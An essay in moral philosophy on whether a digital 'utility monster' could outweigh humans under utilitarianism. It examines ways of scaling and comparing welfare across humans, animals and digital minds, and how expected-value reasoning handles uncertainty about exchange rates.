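Petra is more cautious than Omar and has a stronger claim to the extra pound. Quinn is the most cautious of the three but has the weakest claim. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this odd, because they think risk aversion should affect people's priority more systematically. They also object that the rule treats the more cautious of two people with the same income between £0 and £100 as better off, although people usually think of risk aversion as a burden.

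Matthew Adler has proposed setting utility to 1 at the poverty line instead of at the best outcome. If the line is £20, another pound counts about twice as much for Omar when he has £21 as for Petra when she has £19. Fleurbaey and Zuber think it odd to penalise a cautious person below the poverty line this way.

One proposal is to scale utilities so that everyone has the same utility at the poverty line and gains the same utility from a little extra money there. If everyone is risk averse, an extra pound then always adds more utility for someone below the line than for someone above it.

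This rule would stop a risk-averse monster above the poverty line from taking anything from a human below it. But if the monster's gains from each extra pound fell very slowly and the humans' fell quickly, the monster would get almost everything above what the humans needed to reach the line. The rule also assumes that one poverty line suits everyone, which is doubtful even among humans, since some have greater needs than others.

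### Signs of strong desire

Shulman and Bostrom also object that equal scaling ignores "emotional gloss" and other features people use to judge the strength of a desire. Suppose two passengers want the last seat on a train, and missing it would lower each one's utility by the same fraction of their range. One is distraught and can think of nothing else, while the other is only mildly disappointed, as he is about every setback. Most observers would say the distraught passenger wants the seat more, but the zero-one rule gives the two claims equal weight.

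The observers might be wrong. Tomasik discusses a mind like Mr Spock's in *Star Trek*. It lacks many of the usual signs of emotion, such as physical arousal, but its calculations still embody preferences about how the world should be. If those preferences matter as much as anyone else's, it would be unfair to discount them because Spock stays calm.

Giving weight to emotional signs could also help the monster. Some theories count a preference towards welfare only if it comes with dispositions such as smiling, feeling stressed or focusing attention. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet this requirement. If stronger emotions made a preference count for more, a designer could build a mind with stronger emotions than any human has.

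### Weights that rise with complexity

An obvious repair is to keep everyone's scores between 0 and 1 but multiply them by a weight that rises with the complexity of the mind. Tomasik's comparison of a brain to an election, in which neurons vote for rival actions, supports this. The weight of a preference depends on the size of the majority and the number of voters. When someone pulls a hand out of scalding water, a great many neurons vote strongly for the same action, whereas a thermostat has hardly any voters.

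How quickly the weights should rise is unclear. Tomasik (2009), in *Sentience and brain size*, is unsure whether to give more powerful brains greater weight at all. Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* considers two weights for a chicken, 2/3 and 1/10 of a human's.

Suppose a mind's weight is kᵖ, where k is its complexity divided by a human's and p is a positive number, so a human's weight is always 1. Suppose also that a minimal mind is a millionth as complex as a human, and a digital monster is a thousand times as complex as a human. The table shows the value of p at which 100,000 people balance a given number of minimal minds when everyone's whole range is at stake. The people outweigh the minimal minds at any higher p.

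| Number of minimal minds | Value of p | Weight of a minimal mind | Weight of the monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1/6 | 0.1 | About 3 |
| 1 billion | 2/3 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 100 billion | 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

Protecting the people from a million minimal minds requires the monster to count for only slightly more than three humans. But the more minimal minds there might be, the more steeply the weights have to rise, and the more the monster counts. If p is 1, a monster with its whole range at stake outweighs any group of fewer than 1,000 humans.

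In Shulman and Bostrom's terms, the weights turn a complex digital mind into a super-patient. Its scale isn't longer than a human's, but each part counts for more. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar proposal by Kagan, who would weight an interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, by the moral status of the being that has it. He thinks this status depends on the being's psychological attributes and potentials.

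Weighting minds by complexity would also mean weighting people unequally. If dementia makes a mind less complex, an old woman's pain would count for less as her dementia progressed, even if the pain took up the same fraction of her range.

### A threshold or a cap

Two kinds of weights avoid this dilemma. With a threshold, minds below a certain complexity count for nothing and all other minds count equally. With a cap, weights rise with complexity up to some level, such as a typical human's, and then stay the same. A capped monster counts for no more than one human, so weights can rise as steeply as we like below the cap. If weights below the cap use p = 2, 100 quadrillion minimal minds would balance 100,000 people. But either device would be ad hoc if our only reason for adopting it were that it limits the weight of thermostats and monsters.

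A threshold at consciousness has independent support. Hedonists already hold that a being that feels nothing has no welfare, and many other people would agree that it has no interests to weigh. This threshold excludes the thermostat and probably the bacterium, but not a cookie-eater that enjoys its cookies, or insects if they can feel. Tomasik suggests that a threshold could also require higher-level thoughts and memories, but a requirement strict enough to exclude insects might also exclude newborn babies.

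Grilo objects to any threshold for moral value. He argues that if two systems differ only infinitesimally, one should not have some moral value while the other has none. Since a series of tiny changes could turn any system into any other, he concludes that everything has at least a little moral value. Mathers replies that the same reasoning would show that a million grains of sand are not a heap, because one grain is not a heap and adding a single grain never seems to make one. So there could be a threshold even if there is no obvious place to put it.

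Mathers's reply is persuasive, but a threshold is still harder to accept when combined with the zero-one rule. If weights rose gradually from zero, a small mistake about where they started would matter little. Under equal scaling, a small mistake about the threshold could determine whether a bee counts for nothing or for as much as a person.

The case for a cap at the human level is weaker if it rests on complexity. Shulman and Bostrom report that some people believe humans have a "full moral status" that nothing can exceed. Kagan replies that the psychological capacities said to give humans this status could exist to a superhuman degree. Tomasik's election has no natural limit either, because a larger brain could always have more voters. Shulman and Bostrom think that even if a pleasure can't become more intense once it takes up all of a mind's attention, a larger mind might contain more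 of it because it is "more conscious".

Human equality provides a better argument for a cap. Most people do not think a genius's toothache matters more than anyone else's if both hurt equally. This suggests that beyond some point, extra mental complexity adds no moral weight. People can believe this without having thought about utility monsters.

But all humans count equally only if the cap is no higher than the complexity of the simplest human mind, perhaps a newborn baby's. Some animals probably have minds at least that complex, so under the zero-one rule each of them would count for as much as an adult human.

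## Are digital minds harder to compare with humans than humans are with each other?

Equal scaling can give a bee as much weight as a person, and denying every interpersonal comparison leaves a doctor unable to say that one patient's severed artery matters more than another's papercut. A utilitarian might try to avoid both results by denying comparisons only between humans and digital minds. People could still compare their gains and losses with one another's, but nobody could show that a digital utility monster gained more than humans lost.

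Someone who rejects welfare comparisons between humans and digital minds, but accepts them between humans, needs a reason for treating the two cases differently. The defence works only if there is no fact about how much the monster gains, so it isn't enough to show that digital minds' feelings are hard to discover.

### Anatomy and origin

Because all humans have similar bodies, brains and ancestors, people assume that others feel roughly what they would feel in the same situation. Fischer and Sebo explain how researchers extend this reasoning to other species. Suppose an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's only from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant at 10% of its worst possible welfare is at −0.09, and an ant at 50% of its worst is at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. To estimate such ranges, researchers need something observable that varies with intensity of feeling,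 such as how much information a brain can process. They can rely on it only if feelings have broadly similar structures, functions and origins in both animals.

A digital mind's feelings, if it has any, might differ from an animal's in all three respects. Fischer and Sebo conclude that a given amount of processing might not indicate the same amount of feeling in silicon as in a brain.

This problem is much worse for some digital minds than for others. A detailed copy of a human brain would keep the structure that evolution gave the original. A program trained on human writing might describe pain fluently only because the writing did. Jevons's hypothesis is also harder to dismiss for designed minds. If one human felt everything a thousand times as strongly as her neighbours, something in her biology would have to explain it, but a designer might have deliberately made a digital mind that way.

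However, whether a mind is biological or digital doesn't determine how similar it is to a human mind. In a comment on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, St. Jules argues that the common ancestors of vertebrates and invertebrates were very probably not conscious. If so, feelings evolved separately in humans and octopuses, and a digital copy of a human brain might have more in common with a human than an octopus does.

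Missing similarities also show only that people lack evidence for comparisons. The economist Ng, in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, thinks that people who deny comparability implicitly assume that each mind contains a soul. He thinks evolution, neurology and split-brain experiments show that minds have a biological basis, and concludes that comparisons are possible in principle, though not yet accurate in practice. If feelings can depend on physical processes of any kind, not only biological ones, the same argument would cover digital minds. But the argument doesn't fully establish its conclusion even for humans, because a shared physical basis doesn't guarantee comparability. Chess and draughts, for example, are both played with physical pieces, but there is no fact about how many draughtsmen a knight is worth.

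### Changing places

People also compare lives by imagining themselves in someone else's position. But *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, which revises Harsanyi's method, argues that a spectator can't fully identify with someone whose welfare depends on attributes the spectator couldn't acquire without ceasing to be herself.

Many digital minds would exceed this limit. A woman might be able to imagine waking up as a digital copy of herself, but she would find it harder to imagine being a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as she does, never tires of anything and has no body. Some humans would exceed the limit too. If she would not have been the same person had she been born with a severe intellectual disability, she can't fully put herself in the place of someone who was.

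Even if we cannot imagine a digital mind's experiences, its welfare may still be comparable with ours. Someone who has never had a kidney stone may be unable to imagine the pain, but that pain could still be worse than her toothache.

### Interpreting behaviour

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can interpret another person's behaviour correctly unless the two people's preferences are comparable. *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* finds several faults in his argument but defends a revised version. One objection, from Barry Stroud, is that arguments of this form may show only that people must believe something, not that it is true.

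If Davidson's argument succeeded, it would apply to any being whose behaviour people can interpret, including a digital mind that made plans, bargained and explained what it wanted. So a utilitarian can't use it to defend comparisons among humans and then deny them for every digital mind.

List makes the weaker claim that outward signs such as facial expressions, heartbeat and brain activity can settle comparisons if everyone converts utility into those signs in the same way. Suppose Ann and Bob grimace equally at equal injuries. An observer could still suppose that Bob suffers ten times as much if she also supposed that each unit of his suffering produces a tenth as much grimacing. To rule this out, she has to assume that suffering produces grimacing at the same rate in both.

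Harsanyi thought good scientific method justified the assumption, because if two people behave alike in every relevant way, there is no good reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. List compares this with how people understand speakers of their own language. When another English speaker says "rabbit", the evidence might also fit the theory that he means "undetached rabbit part", but nobody has a reason to adopt that theory.

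The assumption is weaker for a digital mind, which may use human words but have no heartbeat or hormones. Its designer could also double the size of its on-screen grimaces without changing anything else, so its expressions need not relate to its feelings as a human's do. The assumption would be much more reasonable for a copied brain in a faithfully simulated body, since every sign an observer could check would be the same.

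List also describes a method that needs no outward signs. We could count the move from deprivation to plenty as the same gain for everyone, then use each being's preferences over gambles to measure its other gains. People often assume something like this about humans in similar circumstances. It is less clear what deprivation would be for a mind that doesn't eat and feels nothing when someone pauses it. If we chose deletion, the other gains of a mind that barely cared about being deleted would count as enormous, because we would have to stretch a small difference in its preferences to match a large one in ours.

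Agreement between two beings may not be good evidence of comparability either. People who get to know each other increasingly agree about which of them wants something more. Narens and Luce (1983) suspect that this is the main reason people believe utilities are comparable, but argue that the inference is probably faulty. The inference would be weaker still for a program trained to predict human judgements, because it might agree with its user about whose desire was stronger even if it had no desires.

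### Counting noticeable differences

Some differences are too small to perceive, such as a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring welfare in units of the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, and he held that this unit is equal for everyone. Ng later derived this principle from other assumptions, and noted that a calculation must also allow for how long each pleasure lasts.

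Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, show how such a unit could come from people's choices. In their model, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is the person's just-noticeable difference. By convention, psychologists count a difference as noticeable if the person detects it at least 75% of the time. Multiplying all the person's utilities by 100 also multiplies δ by 100, so the number of noticeable steps between two outcomes stays the same. If only one person's situation changes, Argenziano and Gilboa require society to prefer the change exactly when that person does, and to be indifferent when the person can't tell the difference. They prove that, for outcomes separated by whole numbers of noticeable steps, society must then rank by the sum of uᵢ/δᵢ. Each person's weight is the inverse of their just-noticeable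 difference.

They think this often agrees with ordinary moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between a parking space and a shop, while another driver hardly notices them, so the nearer space should go to the disabled driver.

Counting noticeable steps extends to digital minds more easily than the other grounds for comparing humans, but it would favour a mind with finer discrimination. Suppose a cake would take each of ten humans through 10 noticeable steps of enjoyment, 100 in total. A digital mind that records its enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 1 and can distinguish thousandths would go through 1,000 steps if the cake took it from 0 to 1, so it would get the cake. If its designer made it round every value to the nearest tenth, it would go through only 10 steps and the humans would get the cake, even if the rounding made no difference to how good the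 cake felt to the digital mind.

Ordinary software could produce far more extreme results. The standard double-precision number format has about 4.5 quadrillion steps between 1 and 2, and a program that always chose the option with the larger number would detect every one. If the designer added some randomness to the program's choices, it would detect small differences less reliably, and its claim would shrink.

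Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a similar problem with wine. A connoisseur notices many differences between a fine bottle and an ordinary one, so their rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They say this seems unfair because a beginner could learn to appreciate good wine too. If we count future pleasures, it may be worth giving the beginner some of the good wine now. But the same reasoning could justify spending resources to improve the digital mind's precision, because each improvement would increase the number of steps it could enjoy later.

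A utilitarian can reject these results by denying that a just-noticeable difference (jnd) is the same amount of welfare for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem doesn't establish that it is, because their condition on society's preferences is a moral principle, which they summarise as "one person, one jnd". But anyone who rejects this principle because it measures precision instead of pleasure must also reject it for humans, since some humans notice smaller differences than others.

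### Multiplying a machine's rewards

Some programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and a designer might seem able to create a utility monster by making the numbers very large. Suppose a program receives 1 for each berry it collects and −10 for each electric shock. It looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the designer multiplies every reward by 1,000, the expected total for every policy is also 1,000 times as large. The best policy therefore stays the same.

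The way the program learns can stay the same too. In simple methods, each reward changes the program's internal connections in proportion to the reward multiplied by a learning rate. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 1,000 and divides the learning rate by 1,000, every change is as large as before. The two versions end up with identical connections, apart from rounding errors, so it would be absurd to say that one enjoys berries a thousand times as much as the other.

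Even the sign of a reward may be arbitrary. Suppose the program runs forever and the designer adds 11 to the reward at every step. If γ is 0.9, this adds 11/(1 − 0.9) = 110 to the value of every policy, so the best policy is again unchanged. But the reward for a shock is now 1 instead of −10, so an observer can't identify the program's pains by looking for negative rewards.

This shows that reward numbers do not measure welfare, but not that a digital mind's welfare is incomparable with a human's. The program's connections, and any feelings they produce, might still provide a basis for comparison. Human von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have an arbitrary unit too, so if arbitrary units made comparisons impossible, they would also rule out comparisons between humans.

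### Different kinds of experience

Fischer and Sebo raise a possibility that would support the selective denial more directly. For all anyone knows, human pains might all belong to one type of experience and digital pains to another. Then Bob's pain could be more intense than Jeff's, and one digital mind's pain more intense than another's, even if there were no fact about how human pains compare with digital ones.

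A difference in type would not by itself make digital and human experiences incomparable, however. Nausea and toothache are different kinds of experience, but someone who has had both may know which was worse. In the digital case, there might be no mind that could have both kinds. But if surgeons could replace part of a woman's brain with chips, she might feel a human pain one day and a digital one the next, and her preferences between them could connect the two scales. Someone who denies comparability would have to say that no mind could have both, or that the digital pain would change its character once it was part of her.

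It is also unclear why what a mind is made of should determine the type of experience it has. Functionalist theories identify mental states by what they do. On these theories, if a brain were made of chips that did everything neurons do, and it produced the same thoughts and behaviour as a human brain, it would have the same types of experience. The selective denial therefore works best if functionalism is false but digital minds are still conscious.

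The philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a different reason for thinking that some lives can't be compared. As Fischer and Sebo report her view, each species has its own form of life, which sets the standard for how well its members' lives go. One elephant can therefore have a better life than another, but nobody can say that an elephant has a better life than an ant.

On Korsgaard's view, a mind with a form of life quite unlike a human's would be incomparable with humans. The same would be true of Rob, the dog with a severed artery, whom Fischer and Sebo think a medical professional should treat before Jeff. A utilitarian who used the view against the digital monster would therefore also have to give up comparing humans with animals. And some digital minds might be comparable with people, since a copy of a human brain that still wanted friends, work and a family might have a human form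 of life.

### Reasons for optimism

Fischer and Sebo argue that it would be unreasonable to rule out comparisons with digital minds, though they don't claim that such comparisons will succeed. They give four reasons.

Pessimists about welfare comparisons have been wrong before. Some experts thought that comparisons were impossible among humans, and later experts thought the same about comparisons between species, but researchers have found methods that are good enough for some purposes. A sceptic such as Robbins would not accept that these methods work, since he would deny that a pain questionnaire measures what it is meant to. But someone who rejects comparisons only for digital minds already accepts them among humans, and so has to explain why extending them to digital minds must fail when the earlier extensions did not.

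They also point out that some decisions need only a rough comparison. If a firefighter can save either an elephant or an ant, it may be enough to think the elephant is somewhat likely to suffer somewhat more. Other decisions may require knowing only whether each being's experience is good or bad. That is enough to identify changes that benefit some and harm nobody, but it can't resolve a conflict between the monster and the humans.

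Their remaining reasons concern theories of welfare and testimony. Pleasure is private, whereas desires and the goods on an objective list may be partly observable. But being observable does not give them a common unit. An objective list shared by humans and digital minds would provide one, but Fischer and Sebo mention lists that vary between species, which would bring back Korsgaard's problem.

### What a digital mind could report

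Unlike an ant, a digital mind might be able to say whether a theory about its suffering is correct. Fischer and Sebo think it is reasonable at present to be sceptical of what AI systems say, but they hope that research on safety and on how these systems work internally will eventually give people some reason to believe at least some of it.

Even an honest report may not provide a shared scale. A digital mind that rates its pain at 8 out of 10 may be comparing it only with its own other pains. Humans have the same problem, but most can use common experiences, such as burning a finger or stubbing a toe, as reference points. A mind designed from scratch has no memory of such injuries, but a copy of Jeff's brain could say that its present pain is about twice as bad as the broken arm it remembers. If the memory is accurate and a broken arm hurts the copy as much as it hurt Jeff, the copy's pain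 can be measured against Jeff's.

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure a digital mind's preferences. Suppose researchers ask a language model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and find that its choices fit a consistent set of utilities. These utilities would show how strongly the model preferred one outcome relative to another but, by List's argument, not how its preferences compared in strength with a human's.

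Including humans in the outcomes would not solve this. If the model would accept ten shutdowns to spare a human one day of pain, the researchers would learn how much it cares about human pain compared with its own shutdowns. A parent might accept ten days of agony to spare a child one, but it doesn't follow that the child's day would be ten times as bad.

Researchers might instead look inside the model for a signal that rises when the model avoids something or reports distress. The philosopher Williams uses felt pleasures and pains to explain how one person's desires could be comparable with another's. The signal could play the same role for a digital mind only if researchers knew that it accompanied a feeling, and how much feeling went with each unit of it. Choices, internal signals and reports can all help to rank a digital mind's own states, but connecting that ranking to a human scale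 requires a further assumption about what the two minds have in common.

### Changing a copied brain step by step

St. Jules (2024), in *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons*, starts with two brains that are identical, or at least work identically. Each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, so anyone who accepts comparisons within a single mind can also compare these two. This argument helps little in comparing ordinary people, but it applies directly to copied digital minds.

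He then considers two brains that differ only in a few pain-causing neurons. By comparing the less sensitive brain's pain with slightly milder pains in the other, an observer might conclude that the same injury is between 0 and 0.01 units less unpleasant for the less sensitive brain. There may be no fact about the exact amount.

A longer series of such changes can connect very different brains, but the comparison becomes less precise. In one of St. Jules's examples, one change adds between 1 and 4 units of unpleasantness and another removes between 1 and 3, so the combined effect is between −2 and +3. Repeating both changes widens the range to between −4 and +6, so nobody can say whether the final brain suffers more than the original. St. Jules concludes that comparisons become vaguer as minds become less alike, and that the bounds on them may eventually disappear.

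In his comment on Mathers's post, he describes how someone could create a monster by this method. They could copy a human brain and then make a series of changes designed to intensify its experiences. Suppose that the unmodified copy would gain 1 unit from a resource, as a human would, and that each of 20 changes multiplies the gain by a factor within a known range. Ten humans would gain 10 units in total from the same resource.

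| Effect of each change | Lowest total gain | Highest total gain | Whose claim is stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 multiply the gain by 1.2 to 1.8 | 38 | About 127,000 | The monster's |
| 16 multiply it by 1.2 to 1.8, and 4 by 0.9 to 2 | 12 | About 194,000 | The monster's |
| All 20 multiply it by 0.9 to 2 | 0.12 | About 1,050,000 | Undetermined |

In the first row, the monster has the stronger claim because even the lowest total is above 10, although the highest is more than 3,000 times larger. If each change multiplied the gain by 1.2, 13 changes would be enough to pass 10. In the last row, each change might slightly reduce the gain, so after 20 changes the monster might gain much less than a single human.

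One well-understood route between two minds is enough to compare them. Someone could also reach the first monster by a roundabout series of changes whose effects nobody understood, but this would not make the figure of 38 less reliable. St. Jules illustrates how a route can mislead with the simple example of making a change and then reversing it. The brain ends up as it was, so the total effect must be zero, but adding the ranges for the two changes gives a wide interval.

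The argument depends on knowing the effect of each change. St. Jules suggests asking the mind before and after, but he isn't sure its answers would be valid. A change that made pleasures more intense might also alter the mind's memory of earlier pleasures or its use of the word "twice". A designer could reduce this risk by running the old and new versions side by side and checking that their memories matched, which nobody can do with a human.

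The first step, from the human to the copy, is also open to doubt. Mathers replied that he doesn't think the same brain guarantees the same pain in a different body or environment. If the copy felt nothing, or felt a kind of pain that can't be compared with the human's, the remaining changes would not show that the monster can be compared with any human.

### Is this a heap argument?

A critic might say that the chain fails for the same reason as the argument about grains of sand and heaps. Even if no small change seems to make a mind incomparable with the one before it, the last mind may still be incomparable with the first.

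This would be a good objection to the claim that all minds are comparable just because small changes could connect them. But the argument from 20 changes gives each change a size and multiplies the sizes, rather than assuming that a small change makes no difference. Similarly, if a staircase has 20 steps, each between 12 and 18 centimetres high, we can tell without measuring the whole staircase that it is at least 2.4 metres high.

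The critic could reply that "more intense than" has no sharp meaning when the minds differ. Perhaps the second mind's pleasures are clearly more intense than the first's, and the third's than the second's, but there is no fact about whether the twentieth's are more intense than the first's. Intensity would then be unlike height or weight. If B is at least 1.2 times as heavy as A, and C is at least 1.2 times as heavy as B, then C must be at least 1.44 times as heavy as A. To defend the reply, the critic must either reject this reasoning for pleasure or find a change in the series whose effect on intensity has no limits.

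A chain from a human brain to a language model may well contain such a change. At some point the intermediate systems might stop having feelings, or might have no counterpart to the neurons that cause pain. Such a change is less plausible in a chain where each step only makes the same pleasure circuits a little more active. The chain argument therefore supports comparisons with modified human copies much more strongly than it supports comparisons with every possible digital mind.

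### Agony and papercuts

Fischer and Sebo imagine a virtual human, Fob, who has a virtual severed artery, with everything that entails, while Jeff has a papercut. They don't assume that everyone will think Fob has more at stake, but they think the question matters if there is a real chance that he is suffering. The selective denial implies that even if Fob is certainly conscious and in agony, it is not true that he would lose more without help than Jeff would.

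If there is no exchange rate between digital and human welfare, even a million digital minds in agony do not outweigh one human's papercut. Nor could anyone say that Jeff, the human, had more at stake if he had the severed artery and Fob the papercut. A utilitarian who adopted the selective denial to protect humans from a digital monster would therefore have no reason to prefer a human's life to a digital mind's passing convenience.

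If the denial covers every comparison between biological and digital beings, it has another drawback. In another of Fischer and Sebo's cases, a firefighter has time to save either an ant in a burning physical house or a virtual human in a burning virtual house, but not both. They ask whether the firefighter should consider which has the more complex mind and the longer life expectancy, or just flip a coin. If the selective denial is correct, neither complexity nor life expectancy could show that the virtual human would lose more than the ant.

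The denial would also affect people's decisions about their own welfare. Suppose a computer will run a copy of a woman's brain after her death, and she will survive as the copy. A careless installation would leave the copy in agony for a year, but she can prevent this by accepting a papercut now. Accepting the papercut would obviously be prudent. But if human and digital pains are incomparable, she can't say that the agony would be worse for her.

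A utilitarian might reply that she could still add up welfare separately for humans and for digital minds, and approve any change that increased both totals. But in most conflicts over resources, a change that increased one total would reduce the other. If she wanted a rule that ranked every pair of outcomes by the two totals alone and met the other conditions of Sen's version of Arrow's theorem, one group would be a dictator, meaning that the rule would prefer any outcome that gave that group a higher total, whatever happened to the other group.

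She could instead set very wide limits on the exchange rate, so that severe enough agony would outweigh Jeff's papercut. But the same lower limit would let a digital monster outweigh humans if its gains were large enough.

Another option is to deny comparisons only with digital minds that have no close human relatives. This would allow people to help Fob, and the woman to look after her future copy. But a utility monster made from a copied human brain would keep its claim, and no one could say that the agony of a mind designed from scratch was worse than a human's papercut.

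## Does uncertainty about comparability restore the monster's claim?

None of the arguments against comparing the welfare of humans and digital minds is conclusive, so a utilitarian who finds them persuasive should still allow some chance that they fail. Even a small chance may restore the monster's claim, because utilitarians usually weigh a possible gain by its size as well as its probability.

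### Doubting a comparison

Suppose again that an official must choose between giving a resource to the monster, which would gain one of its own units of welfare, and giving it to ten humans, who would each gain one of theirs. If the exchange rate between these units is indeterminate, she has no fact to discover, but if it is only unknown, she is like a doctor who can't tell which of two patients is bleeding more heavily. The doctor has to act on whatever evidence she has, because refusing to guess would leave both patients untreated.

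Fischer and Sebo suggest treating doubts about welfare like other kinds of uncertainty. Researchers could estimate how likely each theory of welfare is to be correct, estimate how much welfare a being would have on each theory, and then combine the results. They mention both precautionary and expected-value principles for doing this. Precaution gives the official little guidance, since she risks a serious mistake either way. She might deprive the monster of an enormous benefit, or deprive ten humans for the sake of a small one. She can get an answer from an expected-value principle, which multiplies each possible gain by its probability and adds up the results.

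### Two calculations

Suppose the official's credence (her degree of confidence) is 90% that one monster unit is worth one human unit, and 10% that it is worth 1,000. In human units, the monster's expected gain is

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9.

The humans would gain 10, which is less than the monster's expected gain, so the monster should get the resource, even though the official thinks it 90% likely that the humans would gain ten times as much as the monster. Any credence above about 0.9% in the higher rate would favour the monster. People reason in a similar way when they evacuate a town because there is a 10% chance that a dam will burst, although the evacuation will probably prove unnecessary.

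But the official could also do the calculation in monster units. A human unit is then worth either 0.001 or 1, and its expected value is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9001.

The ten humans would gain 9.001 and the monster would gain 1, so the humans should get the resource. Both calculations use the same credences and the same two possible exchange rates.

| | If the rate is 1,000 (10% likely) | If the rate is 1 (90% likely) | Expected difference |
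|---|---|---|---|
| In human units | Monster ahead by 990 | Humans ahead by 9 | Monster ahead by 90.9 |
| In monster units | Monster ahead by 0.99 | Humans ahead by 9 | Humans ahead by 8.001 |

Switching to monster units divides the stakes by 1,000 if one monster unit is worth 1,000 human units, but leaves them unchanged if the rate is 1. So besides the two rates and their probabilities, the official needs to know whether the rate would be 1,000 because the monster's unit is larger than it would be at a rate of 1, or because the human unit is smaller.

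Let s be the value of a human unit if the rate is 1,000, divided by its value if the rate is 1. The monster's expected advantage is 0.1 × 990s − 0.9 × 9, which is positive when s is above about 0.08. Calculating in human units means assuming that s is 1, while calculating in monster units means assuming that it is 0.001.

### The two-envelopes problem

The reversal resembles the two-envelope puzzle, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so swapping seems better. But after swapping, you could use the same argument to justify swapping back.

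Ackermans (2025) finds that some versions of this argument fail because they ignore that a unit of measurement is uncertain or variable. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, x is $10 when swapping would double your money and $20 when swapping would halve it. You would gain or lose $10, so there is no reason to swap. Measuring in dollars solves the puzzle, but it isn't obvious what unit the official should use.

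On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that a fixed unit exists when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose pleasure were the number of neurons firing each second in certain parts of the brain. We know the figure for a human, and we think the total for two elephants is equally likely to be half or twice that. The elephants' expected pleasure is then 1.25 times the human's. Since a firing neuron is the same unit whichever figure is right, we can't reverse the calculation to make the human's expected pleasure larger.

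If the uncertainty is moral, Tomasik thinks the problem has no solution. Suppose we know everything about elephants' brains but are torn between a moral view on which each elephant counts as much as a human and another on which each counts a quarter as much. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change which acts are best on that view, but it changes the average of the two views. He concludes that comparing moral views raises the same problem as comparing welfare between people.

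Other moral theories raise the same problem. Halving average welfare to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism but required under total utilitarianism. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses this example to show how hard it is to tell under which theory the stakes are higher.

### Fixing the human unit

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy faced this problem when deciding how much to spend on chickens. In a 2018 post, Holden Karnofsky considered someone with 50% credence that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and 50% that it counts for nothing. If we fix the value of a human, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If we fix the value of a chicken, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and the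 astronomical number dominates the average. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to fix the value of a human but saw no clear principle for choosing.

In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules argues that people know how bad suffering is from their own experience, and that scientific discoveries about its causes don't change how bad it seems. Someone who learns that human brains have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't conclude that her headaches matter less. So when people ask how much a chicken can suffer, they are asking how much of what they already know as suffering is present in the chicken. St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is water. The discovery means that the world contains more water than people had thought, but a liter of liquid water is still the same amount.

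He also points out that fixing the chicken's value fails if there is any chance that chickens feel nothing, because expressing a human's value in chickens would then require dividing by zero. Likewise, if the official thought there was even a 1% chance that a digital monster feels nothing, the value of a human unit in monster units would be infinite or undefined, and the calculation that favoured the humans would break down. In human units, this possibility would add nothing to the monster's expected gain.

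If St. Jules is right, s is 1 and the monster should get the resource. His argument is most convincing when the official has settled on one theory of welfare, such as hedonism, and doubts only how intense the monster's pleasures are. The value of her own pleasures then doesn't depend on what she discovers about the monster's.

However, the argument has the awkward consequence that two parties could agree about all the probabilities and still disagree about whom to help. St. Jules imagines intelligent aliens who know their own kind of suffering from experience but have no direct knowledge of ours. They would fix their own unit, whereas we would fix ours. A monster that reasoned this way would conclude that the humans should get the resource, while the humans would conclude that the monster should. St. Jules accepts such disagreements because each side has access to different facts. This explains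 how they arise, but an impartial utilitarian must still explain why the decision for both should be made from the human's perspective.

### Does the human unit stay the same?

*Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a blog post written in reply, accepts that the expected-value argument works if the human stakes are the same on every hypothesis, but denies that they usually are. In one of its examples, hedonism has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, a donation to global health produces 1 unit of value and a donation to animal welfare produces 500. If it is false, the global health donation produces 1,000 units and the animal welfare donation produces 1, because people's desire to go on living then counts in addition to their pleasure. Global health has the higher expected value, 500.5 against 250.5, even though animal welfare has a 50% chance of being 500 times as good.

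The monster could lose its claim in the same way. Suppose its unit is worth 1,000 human units only if hedonism is true, and the official thinks a human's gain would matter a twentieth as much on hedonism as on the alternative, so s is 0.05. The monster's expected gain is then 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, which is less than the humans' 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.05.

In the comments, St. Jules asks how the post's author compares the strength of desires between individuals. If such comparisons are impossible, nobody can say that a chicken's desires matter less than a person's. The official faces the same question, because her 90% credence in a rate of 1 assumes that, if hedonism is false, the monster's desires can be compared with a human's.

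St. Jules agrees that the value of a human pleasure relative to a human desire is uncertain, so people could fix any of several units. He recommends calculating separately with each unit, then combining the verdicts by a method that doesn't need a common scale, such as a moral parliament. This is an imaginary assembly in which each view has influence in proportion to its credibility. Tomasik also prefers a parliament for moral uncertainty, in which factions bargain and divide resources between their favoured projects.

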